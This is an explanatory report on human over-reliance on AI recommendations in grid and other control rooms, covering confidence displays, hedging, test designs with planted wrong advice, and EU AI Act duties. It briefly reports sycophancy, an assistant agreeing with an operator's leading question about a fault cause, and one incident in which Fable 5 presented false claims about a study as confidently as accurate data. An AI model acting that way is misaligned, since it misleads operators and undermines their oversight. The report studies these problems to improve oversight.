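Poorly calibrated confidence can still usefully rank tasks by how likely a model is to succeed at them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predict its chance of resolving open mathematical problems. On the 87 problems it attempted, its predictions had a discrimination of 0.714. Training can also make stated confidence more useful. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training moved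 most of a model's errors from high to low stated confidence without reducing its accuracy.

### Fluent text as a confidence signal

Most answers come without a confidence percentage, so readers judge them by how they sound. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe how assertive phrasing, citations and an orderly structure can make text seem authoritative. A model can write an invented fact as fluently as a true one. Length may add to the effect, since a three-paragraph diagnosis looks like it took more work than a single line.

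Language-model assistants express doubt too rarely for operators to rely on it as a warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure", so an operator who trusted every unhedged answer would have accepted most of the errors. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those without one. Hedges therefore help distinguish wrong answers from right ones, but only weakly, with a discrimination of 0.56.

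Poelitz and colleagues showed online participants recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI system chose and placed a piece that the person couldn't see. The system had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time. Participants who saw its original messages could not tell right placements from wrong ones. They rated the system's apparent confidence at 85.5 out of 100 and the chance that it was right at 77.6.

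Detail had a different effect from tone. When the message also described the chosen piece precisely, participants found the assistant just as confident but rated its chance of being right lower, at 67.3. They could compare the description with what the person had asked for. Similarly, a control-room operator can check "I will open coupler 2 at the northern substation" more readily than "I have prepared the switching plan", which gives no details to check.

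### Hedges help when they are in the right place

The same experiment tested hedges. Its 210 participants, all UK residents, each saw one version of the messages and said whether they would accept each placement. Those who saw the original messages accepted 78% of the wrong ones. Another group saw the precise descriptions, with doubt expressed about roughly half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. They accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0.

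The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which no real assistant could do. If people rejected every hedged placement and went on accepting 78% of the other wrong ones, they would accept about 39% of all wrong placements. The result therefore shows that people act on a reliable hedge, but not that hedging makes them better at examining unhedged advice.

For a realistic version, Poelitz and colleagues added a hedge whenever the model's stated confidence was spread widely across the pieces. That confidence was no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones in the study. The hedges made the system seem less confident but didn't help people make better decisions, and the researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

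Across three models and a larger set of placements, hedging the less certain half would have flagged 57–68% of the wrong placements and 41–48% of the right ones. If those rates applied to 90 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, an operator would see about 46 hedges, with about 40 on right recommendations and only 6 on wrong ones.

The model's uncertainty also did not reflect one common cause of error. It rose when the person's description was vague, but hardly changed when the board contained several similar pieces, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. A power grid has many similar objects, such as parallel circuits with almost identical names, and an assistant could confuse two of them without expressing more doubt than usual.

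More detailed uncertainty displays haven't solved the problem of over-reliance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 US adults eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty display, while the others saw uncertainty for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

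| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Highlighting uncertain words significantly increased agreement with the model. The step display led people to search the web less often, for 25% of the questions compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that this display let people assess reliability without outside sources, but none of the displays improved accuracy. Searching less may matter more where an outside source is better than the model. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and the researchers did not select them for accurate uncertainty estimates.

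The wording of a hedge can also affect how much people rely on an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. A company still needs to know when the assistant is likely to be wrong before it chooses the wording.

### Conversation or dashboard

A conversational interface can increase over-reliance even when it presents the same evidence as a dashboard. Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, using software that detects cyberattacks on drones. Their 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning but did not work as drone operators.

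Each participant reviewed 20 alerts after the event. The software had classified 14 of them correctly and 6 incorrectly. One group saw only the software's verdict. A second could explore the reasons through charts and controls on a dashboard. A third asked a language model, which ran the same analyses and summarised them in text. Participants made a decision before and after using their assigned interface. The researchers included both high-confidence errors and low-confidence correct verdicts, so participants could not rely on the software's confidence figure.

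| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Changed a wrong answer after right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer after wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The conversation scored slightly higher than the dashboard for understanding (3.78 against 3.68), usefulness and related qualities (4.10 against 3.90) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). Yet the conversation group was the least likely to keep a right answer when the software was wrong. Someone who always agreed with the software would have been correct 70% of the time, almost the same rate as the conversation group.

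If the averages cover yes-or-no decisions on all 20 alerts, they imply that people accepted wrong advice about 70% of the time with the verdict alone, 70% with the dashboard and 80% with the conversation. People accepted correct advice about 76%, 93% and 93% of the time, respectively. By this calculation, the dashboard improved accuracy by helping people accept correct verdicts, as the display of reasoning did in the vehicle experiment, and the conversation offset part of that gain by leading people to accept more wrong verdicts.

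The groups had about 19 people each, and the reported statistical tests compare all three groups at once rather than the conversation directly with the dashboard. The figure for keeping a right answer is also based on few decisions, because each person saw only six wrong verdicts and a case counted only if they started with the right answer. The experiment gives reason for caution about conversational explanations, but it can't provide an error rate for control rooms.

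### Confidence across several steps

An assistant that works as an agent carries out a series of steps. To propose a switching plan, it might identify the alarm, find the line, retrieve its limit, choose a forecast, run a simulation and continue until it has ten results that depend on one another. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

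0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a screen shows "95%" beside each step of a ten-step plan, and errors in the steps are independent, the whole plan has only about a 60% chance of being free of errors. For the whole plan to have a 95% chance, each step would need to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Real errors may not be independent. The whole plan could be right anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two errors ever occur in the same run, to 95% of the time, if they all occur in the same runs. A developer cannot tell where a plan falls in this range from the step figures alone, and has to run complete tasks and record how often the final result is right.

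Sánchez's results show that accuracy can fall on longer tasks. With irrelevant documents present, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered all the questions designed to require two linked look-ups, but only 67% of those designed to require five. Its stated confidence was still at least 90% for almost all its answers. Across the six models, accuracy on the five-look-up questions ranged from 38% to 71%. There were only seven of these questions, each asked three times, and Sánchez did not prove that every look-up was necessary.

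Checks between steps can prevent errors from building up. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and a check finds and corrects 80% of the errors, that chance rises to 99%, and the chance that all ten steps are right rises from 60% to about 90%. The operator should see one confidence figure for the final plan, with the least certain step named beside it. A separate percentage for every step would be harder to interpret and might discourage checking, as the step display did in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment.

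### When the assistant agrees with a mistake

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that it can reinforce existing beliefs and discourage people from evaluating an answer critically. An operator who asks, "The storm tripped the northern line, didn't it?" has already suggested a cause. If the assistant agrees and adds a fluent explanation, the operator may take this as a second opinion.

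Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time about whether a storm caused a fault, and an assistant is independently right 80% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. But if the assistant always repeats the operator's view, the chance that they are right stays at 70%. Asking the same leading question ten times doesn't help, because every answer starts from the same suggestion.

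A neutral question, such as "What could have tripped the northern line?", makes the assistant less likely to repeat the operator's own view. In a judgement-first procedure, the assistant should also not see the operator's recorded answer until it has given its own. Otherwise, it could repeat that answer instead of providing the separate judgement the procedure is meant to produce.

The assistant should ask for clarification when an instruction is unclear. In Poelitz and colleagues' tests with images, GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The models often repeated the person's vague description instead. If an operator asks about "the northern line" and the assistant repeats that phrase in its reply, the operator can't tell which of two parallel circuits it has chosen, so the interface should require a unique equipment number.

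### Source links and power-flow checks

A source link lets an operator compare an answer with the procedure it cites. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises mixed evidence: access to sources may help people find wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the source gives the answer little support. A link helps only if someone opens it. It should lead to the exact clause and show its version and date. Even then, a genuine clause may apply to a different transformer from the one the operator is asking about.

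A link also supports only the statement it is attached to. Sánchez describes a session in which Fable 5 used the same confident tone to present accurate tables and three false claims about how the study worked. This was a single incident, but a control-room answer could fail in the same way. An operator might confirm a power line's loading from a linked measurement and then accept an unsupported explanation of why it had risen.

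A power-flow solver is a better safeguard for numbers than a link. It calculates the load on each line from a model of the grid and gives the same result for the same inputs and settings. In Mylonas and colleagues' system, a software layer copies every number from these calculations into the answer, with its unit and time. Without the layer, only 39.2% of the model's answers had numbers that the calculations supported.

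The solver cannot detect whether the assistant set up the right problem. If the assistant simulates the wrong circuit or uses yesterday's layout, the operator receives an accurate answer to a different problem. The screen should therefore show the equipment number, grid layout and forecast time used in the calculation. Like any simulator check, the solver also cannot detect a faulty forecast.

The solver's result does not show how likely the plan is to work. The assistant can explain that probability in words, but it should take its value from the record of past forecast errors.

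## Testing a display for over-reliance

Even an accurate, easy-to-read confidence figure can lead operators to accept more wrong advice. To find out whether it does, a company has to give operators advice it knows is wrong and record how they respond. The GridOptions and MAHALO evaluations did not do this.

This section describes a test for a hypothetical grid tool. When the tool forecasts an overload, it recommends a switching plan and calculates the percentage chance that the plan will keep every line within its limit for the next two hours. The company has 30 operators and wants to know whether to show them that percentage.

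### Defining a harmful acceptance

The company first has to define the event it wants to prevent, which for this tool is a harmful acceptance. This occurs when an operator carries out a recommended plan that would overload a line within two hours, even though evidence available before the deadline could have revealed the problem.

Two experienced operators who are not taking part should try to find each error before the test. If they can't find it in the time allowed, the case should not count towards over-reliance.

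Operators may also change a plan before using it. An operator might carry out four of its five switching actions and leave out the one that causes the overload. The company can score such cases by running the operator's actual switching through a simulator. If the planted error still overloads a line, the operator has accepted the error.

### The displays to compare

The operators use three versions of the same screen:

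- **No confidence:** the recommended plan and its predicted line loadings
- **Overall reliability:** the same information, plus "right in 87% of cases like today's"
- **Case-by-case confidence:** the same information, plus a percentage for this particular plan

The overall figure is needed because people may become more careful simply by learning that the tool makes mistakes. McGuirl and Sarter also gave their comparison group of pilots an overall figure.

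Each operator uses all three screens, on separate days and with different cases. Five operators follow each of the six possible orders. Having every operator use every screen removes most of the effect of differences between people, but what an operator learns on one day can affect their results on the next. The analyst should therefore also compare the screens using only each operator's first day, although that leaves just ten people per screen.

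Operators should also solve some of the cases without the tool. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms. In cases where the AI had missed a lesion, radiologists working alone had a sensitivity of 71%, compared with 39% for those using the AI. Without the result for radiologists working alone, the 39% might only have meant that the lesions were hard to see.

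### Planting wrong advice

On each day, the operator receives 60 recommendations from difficult days on the grid:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 52 | 8 |

The percentages are calibrated on these cases, so they don't mislead operators who take them literally. The test includes wrong advice at both confidence levels because a confidence signal can help operators catch errors at one level and make them miss errors at the other. If all the wrong advice had low confidence, an operator could catch every error by rejecting anything marked 70%, and the display would look far better than it is.

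The errors in a test should resemble the tool's own past mistakes, such as using yesterday's grid layout or a faulty wind reading. They should also be more common in hard cases, as they were in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on avoiding ship collisions. If a test spreads errors evenly over easy and hard cases, operators will catch some that they would miss in practice.

Each case should appear with right advice for some operators and wrong advice for others. Otherwise, a difference in how operators respond to right and wrong advice might come from the cases themselves, which is a weakness of Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle experiment. The company can vary the advice separately at each confidence level, which keeps the percentages calibrated.

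Developers of an air traffic tool could search for natural errors instead of inventing them. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator that runs a single sector at about 50 times normal speed. Qualified controllers can observe, question and replay an AI agent's actions, and intervene in them. Developers could use fast runs to find situations in which the agent fails, then give controllers the same situations at normal speed.

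Before the test, operators should practise with each screen and learn what its figures mean. They should know that the tool can be wrong, but not how many errors the test contains. They should not see the right answer after each decision, because they rarely get that feedback at work.

### What to record

The software should log when the advice appeared, what evidence the operator opened, when the operator decided, and every switching action that followed. The company can use the log to separate operators who never opened the evidence that exposed an error from those who opened it and still accepted the plan. A better prompt to check might help the first group, while the second may need a clearer display of the evidence.

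| Measure | What it helps answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice, at each confidence level | How often do people over-rely, and does a high figure make it worse? | Each person meets only a few errors |
| Rejection of right advice | What does the extra caution cost? | Operators may reject a good plan because they have an equally good one |
| Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) | Do people tell right advice from wrong better, or just agree more or less often? | Both need many decisions on right and wrong advice |
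| Time to decide | Is there still time for the remedy to work? | A fast decision may be skilled or careless |
| Workload | Could operators keep this up for a whole shift? | Ratings and physical measurements may disagree |
| Evidence consulted | Did the operator look where the error was visible? | People can look at an error without noticing it |

The mammogram study suggests that how much people look is a poor measure of whether they find errors. Where the AI had missed a lesion, radiologists using it made 0.44 eye fixations per second, compared with 0.47 for those working alone. Their fixation rate was only about 6% lower, but their sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower.

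The small number of errors also makes it hard to calculate d′ for each person. If an operator accepts neither of the two wrong plans marked 95%, F is zero and z(F) is infinite. Analysts often add half to the number accepted and one to the number of cases, which turns 0 out of 2 into 0.5 out of 3, or 17%. With so few cases, the result depends more on the correction than on what the operator did. A statistical model that estimates d′ for all 30 operators together is a better choice.

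### Setting the pass mark first

Once the results are in, almost any display will look better on some measure. The company should therefore write down the pass mark before the test and keep it. For the case-by-case display, compared with the screen that shows no confidence, it might require that:

- operators accept at least 10 percentage points less of the wrong advice overall
- acceptance of wrong advice marked 95% rises by no more than 5 points
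- rejection of right advice rises by no more than 5 points
- operators make 95% of their decisions before the deadline

These numbers are examples. The right limits depend on how much harm each error does and how much time a remedy needs.

The company also has to check whether the test is large enough to apply its limits. If 30 operators each see two high-confidence errors per display, the company will have 60 decisions about such errors for each display. If operators accept half of the errors, the 95% interval around that rate is about ±13 points, even if all 60 decisions are independent. The test is therefore too small to show that an increase in the rate stays below 5 points.

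Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 384 decisions on wrong high-confidence advice, or 13 per operator. Because only 5% of advice marked 95% should be wrong, each operator would have to judge 260 such recommendations on each screen. At three minutes each, that would take 13 hours per screen. The company could plant extra errors, but the 95% figure would then be false. The company may have to accept a wider interval and report it when approving the display.

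### When every summary measure improves

Suppose the test produces these results:

| | No confidence | Case-by-case confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 88% |
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong advice marked 70% accepted | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong advice marked 95% accepted | 50% | 90% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.04 | 1.39 |
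| Response bias (c) | −0.52 | −0.95 |

(On the screen without confidence, operators could not see the 70% and 95% figures. The table sorts their decisions by the figures that the tool calculated.)

With the confidence figure, operators trust the tool more, make more correct decisions and have higher sensitivity (d′), but they also accept more wrong advice. Overall accuracy rises because 52 of the 60 recommendations are right, so the gain from accepting more of them outweighs the additional errors. Sensitivity rises for the same reason. The over-reliance shows only in the acceptance of wrong advice and the shift in c.

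Over 60 recommendations, an operator using the confidence figure rejects 5.2 fewer right plans but accepts 0.8 more wrong ones. The display therefore does more harm than good if accepting a wrong plan is more than 6.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

The rise in d′ might also come mostly from operators following the confidence percentage rather than judging the plans themselves. An operator who accepted every plan marked 95% and rejected every plan marked 70%, without looking at any of them, would have a d′ of about 1.29. The analyst should also calculate d′ separately for each confidence level, because following the percentage can't raise the score within a single level.

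Trust ratings are an even weaker guide because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. A company can use a trust questionnaire to learn why operators dislike a screen, but it cannot replace counting the wrong plans they accepted.

### When failures are rare

In this test, about one recommendation in eight is wrong. That is far more than operators should see on an ordinary day, and people look harder for errors when errors are common. In one experiment on how pilots diagnose automation failures, participants were more accurate when failures occurred on 75% of trials than on 25%. The test can still compare displays if the extra watchfulness affects them all about equally, but it probably underestimates how often operators would accept a wrong recommendation at work.

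A simulated air traffic experiment published in 2025, with 192 participants, avoided this problem by having the automation fail only once. Some participants had software that highlighted aircraft in conflict or near conflict, but had to separate the aircraft themselves. Others had software that resolved the conflicts for them. Two other groups had both kinds of software.

| Software provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the group that had only the resolving software |
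|---|---|---|
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |
| Resolving only | Resolving | – |
| Both | Resolving only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |

When the highlighting worked, people with both kinds of software also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with only the resolving software. But when the highlighting failed too, people did worse than if they had never had it. The researchers concluded that participants had relied too much on the highlighting to show them where to look.

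Confidence figures also direct attention, so they could have the same effect. A low figure beside a wrong plan works like reliable highlighting. If the figure is high, the operator gets wrong advice and no warning. The grid company can test both situations by dividing its operators into three groups of ten. Each group completes an ordinary session in which one plan is wrong. One group sees no confidence figures, one sees the wrong plan marked 70%, and one sees it marked 98%. This session has to come before the main test, while the operators have no reason to expect frequent errors.

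The drawback is that each person provides only one decision. If the four air traffic groups were equal in size, each had 48 people, and the 8-point difference amounts to about four people. With ten operators in a group, one person changes the result by 10 points.

Even a perfect result from a small group is weak evidence of safety. If none of n operators accepts the wrong plan, the 95% upper bound on the true acceptance rate is

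1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 operators, the bound is about 9.5%. If the true rate were 9.5%, there would still be a 5% chance that all 30 would reject the plan. For a group of ten, the bound is 26%. The next table gives the number of operators needed to rule out a given rate:

| True acceptance rate to rule out | Operators needed if nobody accepts | Operators needed if one person accepts |
|---|---|---|
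| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 2% or more | 149 | 236 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Few control rooms have 299 operators, so a single company is unlikely to be able to show that operators accept a rare error less than 1% of the time. But a small test can still show that a display isn't ready, for example if seven out of ten operators accept the wrong plan when it is marked 98% confident.

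A possible compromise is to show each person several failures. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* used a similar air traffic task in which the software failed on six conflicts. Six errors for each of 30 operators would give 180 decisions, but one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.2, analysts divide 180 by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2, or 2, so the decisions carry about as much information as 90 independent ones. If nobody accepted an error, the upper bound would fall from 9.5% to about 3.3%.

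Operators might become more watchful after the first of those failures, though not everyone does. General Aviation News (2009) quotes a researcher who expected one automation failure to make people in an air traffic simulation more cautious, but the groups with more automation were still slower to notice the next failure. The grid company should report the first failure separately from the later ones so readers can see whether behaviour changed.

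### A power-grid study with one participant

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT, a neural-network tool that recommends actions that would keep a grid within its limits if a line or transformer failed. One participant worked through seven scenarios with and without the tool in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

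The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of control-room operation. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* that the study took a lot of time and that the pandemic had made operators hard to recruit. They planned a larger study with several engineers.

The researchers recorded how long he took, how much he changed on the grid and which limits his solution still broke. They also measured his heart rate and asked about workload and trust. In five of the seven scenarios, he rated ACAT lower than the written operating procedures on every trust scale. He said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified equipment by number instead of by substation name. It also often recommended cutting customers' power, which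 operators treat as a last resort, although he solved every scenario without doing so.

This was mostly under-reliance. Wenskovitch and colleagues describe no deliberately wrong advice, so we can't tell from the study how often he would have accepted it. He would probably have done well on a test that included wrong advice, but only because he ignored the tool so often. For this reason, the grid company's pass mark also limits how often correct advice can be rejected.

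The study also showed that repeating a scenario can distort measurements. In one easy scenario, the participant took 591 seconds without ACAT on his first attempt and 194 seconds on his second. On his third attempt, with ACAT available, his recorded time was zero because he remembered the solution. A test of a display's effect should therefore show each operator a given case only once.

In another scenario, the operator used ACAT while working out a solution on the practice console that removed every violation. On the console that represented the real grid, he left out one of the actions because he was confident he didn't need it, and some violations remained. A log of the practice console alone would have shown a perfect decision, so a test has to score what the operator finally does to the grid.

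### A chemical plant with four levels of support

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, used a simulator of a formaldehyde plant with 80 different alarms. Most of their 92 participants were chemical engineering master's students, and a few were university staff. After an hour of training, each person spent an hour on three equipment failures of increasing difficulty.

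| Group | Alarms | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked by importance | Procedures on paper |
| 2 | Ranked by importance | Procedures on paper |
| 3 | Ranked by importance | Procedures on screen |
| 4 | Ranked by importance | Procedures on screen and suggestions from an AI system |

The paper reports the researchers' observations and doesn't compare the groups' scores. Many people in the AI group preferred the written procedures, and some turned to the AI only when short of time. When the AI's suggestions seemed to conflict with the procedures, participants stopped using the AI. Others skipped crucial steps while following it, and several didn't notice its suggestions straight away.

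If an operator never sees a wrong suggestion and so doesn't follow it, the log may record a correct rejection. Participants also had to press a button to acknowledge the AI's suggestions, and many forgot. One person pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake because it was the same colour as the button for closing a window. A test of over-reliance should separate decisions from missed messages and accidental clicks, for example by asking operators about unclear cases straight after the session.

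Questions asked during a task can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Amazu and colleagues questioned participants three times in each scenario without pausing the simulator, and some participants found this intrusive. The researchers asked the AI group what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do. Such questions could prompt someone to read advice they would otherwise have missed, or to doubt advice they were about to accept. When comparing displays, it's safer to ask these questions in practice sessions or at the end of a case.

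The researchers recommend that operators try to solve a problem themselves first and call up the AI's suggestions only if they need them. That is close to the judgement-first procedure, but the experiment did not compare it with showing the advice immediately. It also did not compare groups that saw the AI's confidence in different forms, so it can't show which display works best.

### What AI4REALNET plans to measure

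The European project AI4REALNET has a broader test plan. CORDIS reports that it contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Some tests use software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures, while others measure workload, trust and user experience. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns.

The project had published no results with operators from these campaigns by 22 May 2026, according to the list of its outputs on CORDIS. The only operator evaluation listed is the GridOptions study. Bessa gives March 2027 as the project's end date, so results may still appear.

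A plan with 62 indicators could still miss over-reliance if none of them measures how often people accept wrong advice. The simulated failures would be a good opportunity to measure this, because an AI tool is likely to go wrong during them. The project would need to let operators act on the tool's advice and to score their responses to right and wrong recommendations separately.

### From online studies to live operation

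Evaluating a display fully takes more than one kind of test. Cheaper tests suit early comparisons between designs, while more realistic tests have fewer participants and produce fewer errors to study.

| Setting | What a company can learn | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Online study | Whether people misread a format, and which of several designs leads them to accept more wrong advice | How trained operators behave when a real grid is at stake |
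| Student simulation | How deadlines, a second task or a rare failure affect reliance | How experience and professional habits change the result |
| Full simulator with licensed operators | Whether the intended users catch realistic errors in time | The rate of very rare mistakes |
| Silent trial beside live operation | Whether the tool's confidence is calibrated in current conditions | Whether people over-rely, because they don't see the advice |
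| Monitoring after deployment | Whether accuracy or checking habits are changing | What would have happened with another display |

Licensed operators are the best participants, but their time is scarce. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, military operators looked for undersea threats with help from software. They were available only during a short training period, so they never did the task without the software while tired, and the researchers had to use an earlier study for that comparison. A grid company that has only one day of operators' time to test a confidence display should prioritize comparing the same tool with and without the confidence figure.

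Existing training material can make simulator tests more realistic. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI agents on the regulator-certified exercises that trainee controllers take, with expert instructors helping to judge the agents. This tests how well the agent controls traffic. To test reliance, a company could have controllers do the same exercises with the agent's advice, including some advice that the instructors know is wrong.

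In a silent trial, the tool works on live data but its advice stays hidden from the people on duty. After a few months, engineers can compare its stated confidence with what happened. They can also collect its real mistakes and plant them in simulator sessions for off-duty operators, with the confidence figures that the tool actually produced.

### Watching for drift after deployment

A display that passes its test can become unsafe later if the tool's calibration changes or operators stop checking its output, so the company has to monitor both.

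If the tool marks 200 recommendations in a month as 95% likely to be correct, about 10 of them should be wrong. The company could investigate whenever it finds 17 or more errors in a month. If errors are independent, a calibrated tool would reach that threshold by chance in about 2.4% of months. A tool whose accuracy had fallen to 90% would reach it in about 80% of months.

With only 50 recommendations a month, the same approach works poorly. An alarm set at six errors would be false in about 4% of months, but it would detect a fall to 90% accuracy in a given month only 38% of the time. The company may therefore need several months to notice a change, and even longer if the problem occurs only in storms.

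Engineers should score every recommendation, including those that operators rejected. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations marked 90% confident, and 100 are wrong. Operators reject 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. Of the recommendations they accept, 855 are right and 40 are wrong, so the tool appears to be right 95.5% of the time. A year later, operators check less and reject only 20 wrong ones and 20 right ones. The accepted recommendations are now right 91.7% of the time, so the tool seems to have got worse even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

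To avoid this mistake, engineers can later run each rejected plan through a simulator, using the actual weather and demand. The simulator may have faults, but including its results is far more informative than looking at the accepted plans alone.

Operators' opinions can add to this record. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), written for a particle detector at CERN, suggests a panel on which operators mark each AI suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. If a later simulation shows that a plan marked correct would have overloaded a line, the company has found a likely case of over-reliance and can look at what the operator checked. The marks are a poor measure of the tool's accuracy, because an operator who accepts a wrong suggestion will probably mark it correct.

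A drop in checking can reflect good judgment or complacency, depending on which plans operators stop checking. If they check fewer plans marked 98%, they may have learned to spend their time where it does more good. If they check only half of the plans marked 70%, when they used to check nearly all of them, they are probably becoming complacent. Shorter checks can also be a warning sign, since one that used to take five minutes and now takes 20 seconds may have become a routine click. Managers should look at these figures for whole teams, because operators who think someone is counting the panels they open may open them without reading.

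The company cannot tell from its logs whether operators would catch a serious error that has not yet happened. It can test this by including one wrong plan, unannounced, on regular training days. If 30 operators each review a wrong plan four times a year, the company gets 120 decisions. If nobody accepts a wrong plan, the upper bound on the acceptance rate would be about 2.5% if the decisions were independent, and somewhat higher in practice because the same people take part each time. Operators will also come to expect an error on training days, so some of those days should have no planted error.

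The calibration test after each update to the tool should include some cases that the tool's developers have never seen. If the update changes which plans get high confidence, operators need to be tested again too, because they formed their habits using the old version.

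## What laws and sector guidance require

Whether a company must run tests like these depends on where it operates and what its tool does. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is binding law and explicitly mentions automation bias, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. Most sector guidance is voluntary, and regulators in several US states are still finding out which AI tools their utilities use.

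### Which tools the AI Act treats as high-risk

The Act's strictest design rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That entry leaves out railways, air traffic and most process plants. The Act covers AI in those sectors mainly through the product laws listed in Annex I.

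The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act's definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation does not qualify.

A tool that recommends switching plans may or may not count as a safety component under the Act. Its purpose looks like safety if the supplier sells it to prevent overloads, but the supplier can call the purpose optimisation if it sells the same software to reduce the cost of managing congestion. An authority could argue that a bad plan might black out a hospital, so the tool's failure would endanger people however the supplier markets it. The Act's examples of infrastructure safety components, such as water-pressure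 monitoring, don't settle the question.

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and, for example, only improves the result of work a person has already completed. A tool that comments on a plan the operator has already chosen is more likely to qualify than one that proposes the plan. The supplier must document why the exemption applies before selling the tool, and authorities can ask to see that documentation.

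### When the duties start

The Omnibus is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on how a system comes to be high-risk:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Safety components in the infrastructure listed in Annex III, such as electricity supply | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
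| Safety components of products under Section A of Annex I, such as some pressure equipment in process plants | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| AI in machinery | Equivalent requirements, added to the machinery law, must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| AI in rail and aviation products under Section B of Annex I | No direct date for the design duties, which are to arrive through each sector's own rules |

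A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A switching tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be sold to new control rooms in 2030 without meeting Articles 13 to 15. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason not to fix a poor confidence display, since redesigning it might count as a significant change.

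The AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, including suppliers based outside the EU (Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### What Articles 13, 14 and 15 ask for

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy users can expect, how the supplier measured it, and any foreseeable conditions that could change it. For example, a supplier that knows its system's forecasts get worse in storms must disclose this.

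Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject its advice, stop it safely, and remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on its output. The article mentions this tendency particularly for systems that recommend decisions, as most control-room tools do. However, awareness is a weak safeguard. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, pilots did better when they could also see when the aid was likely to be wrong.

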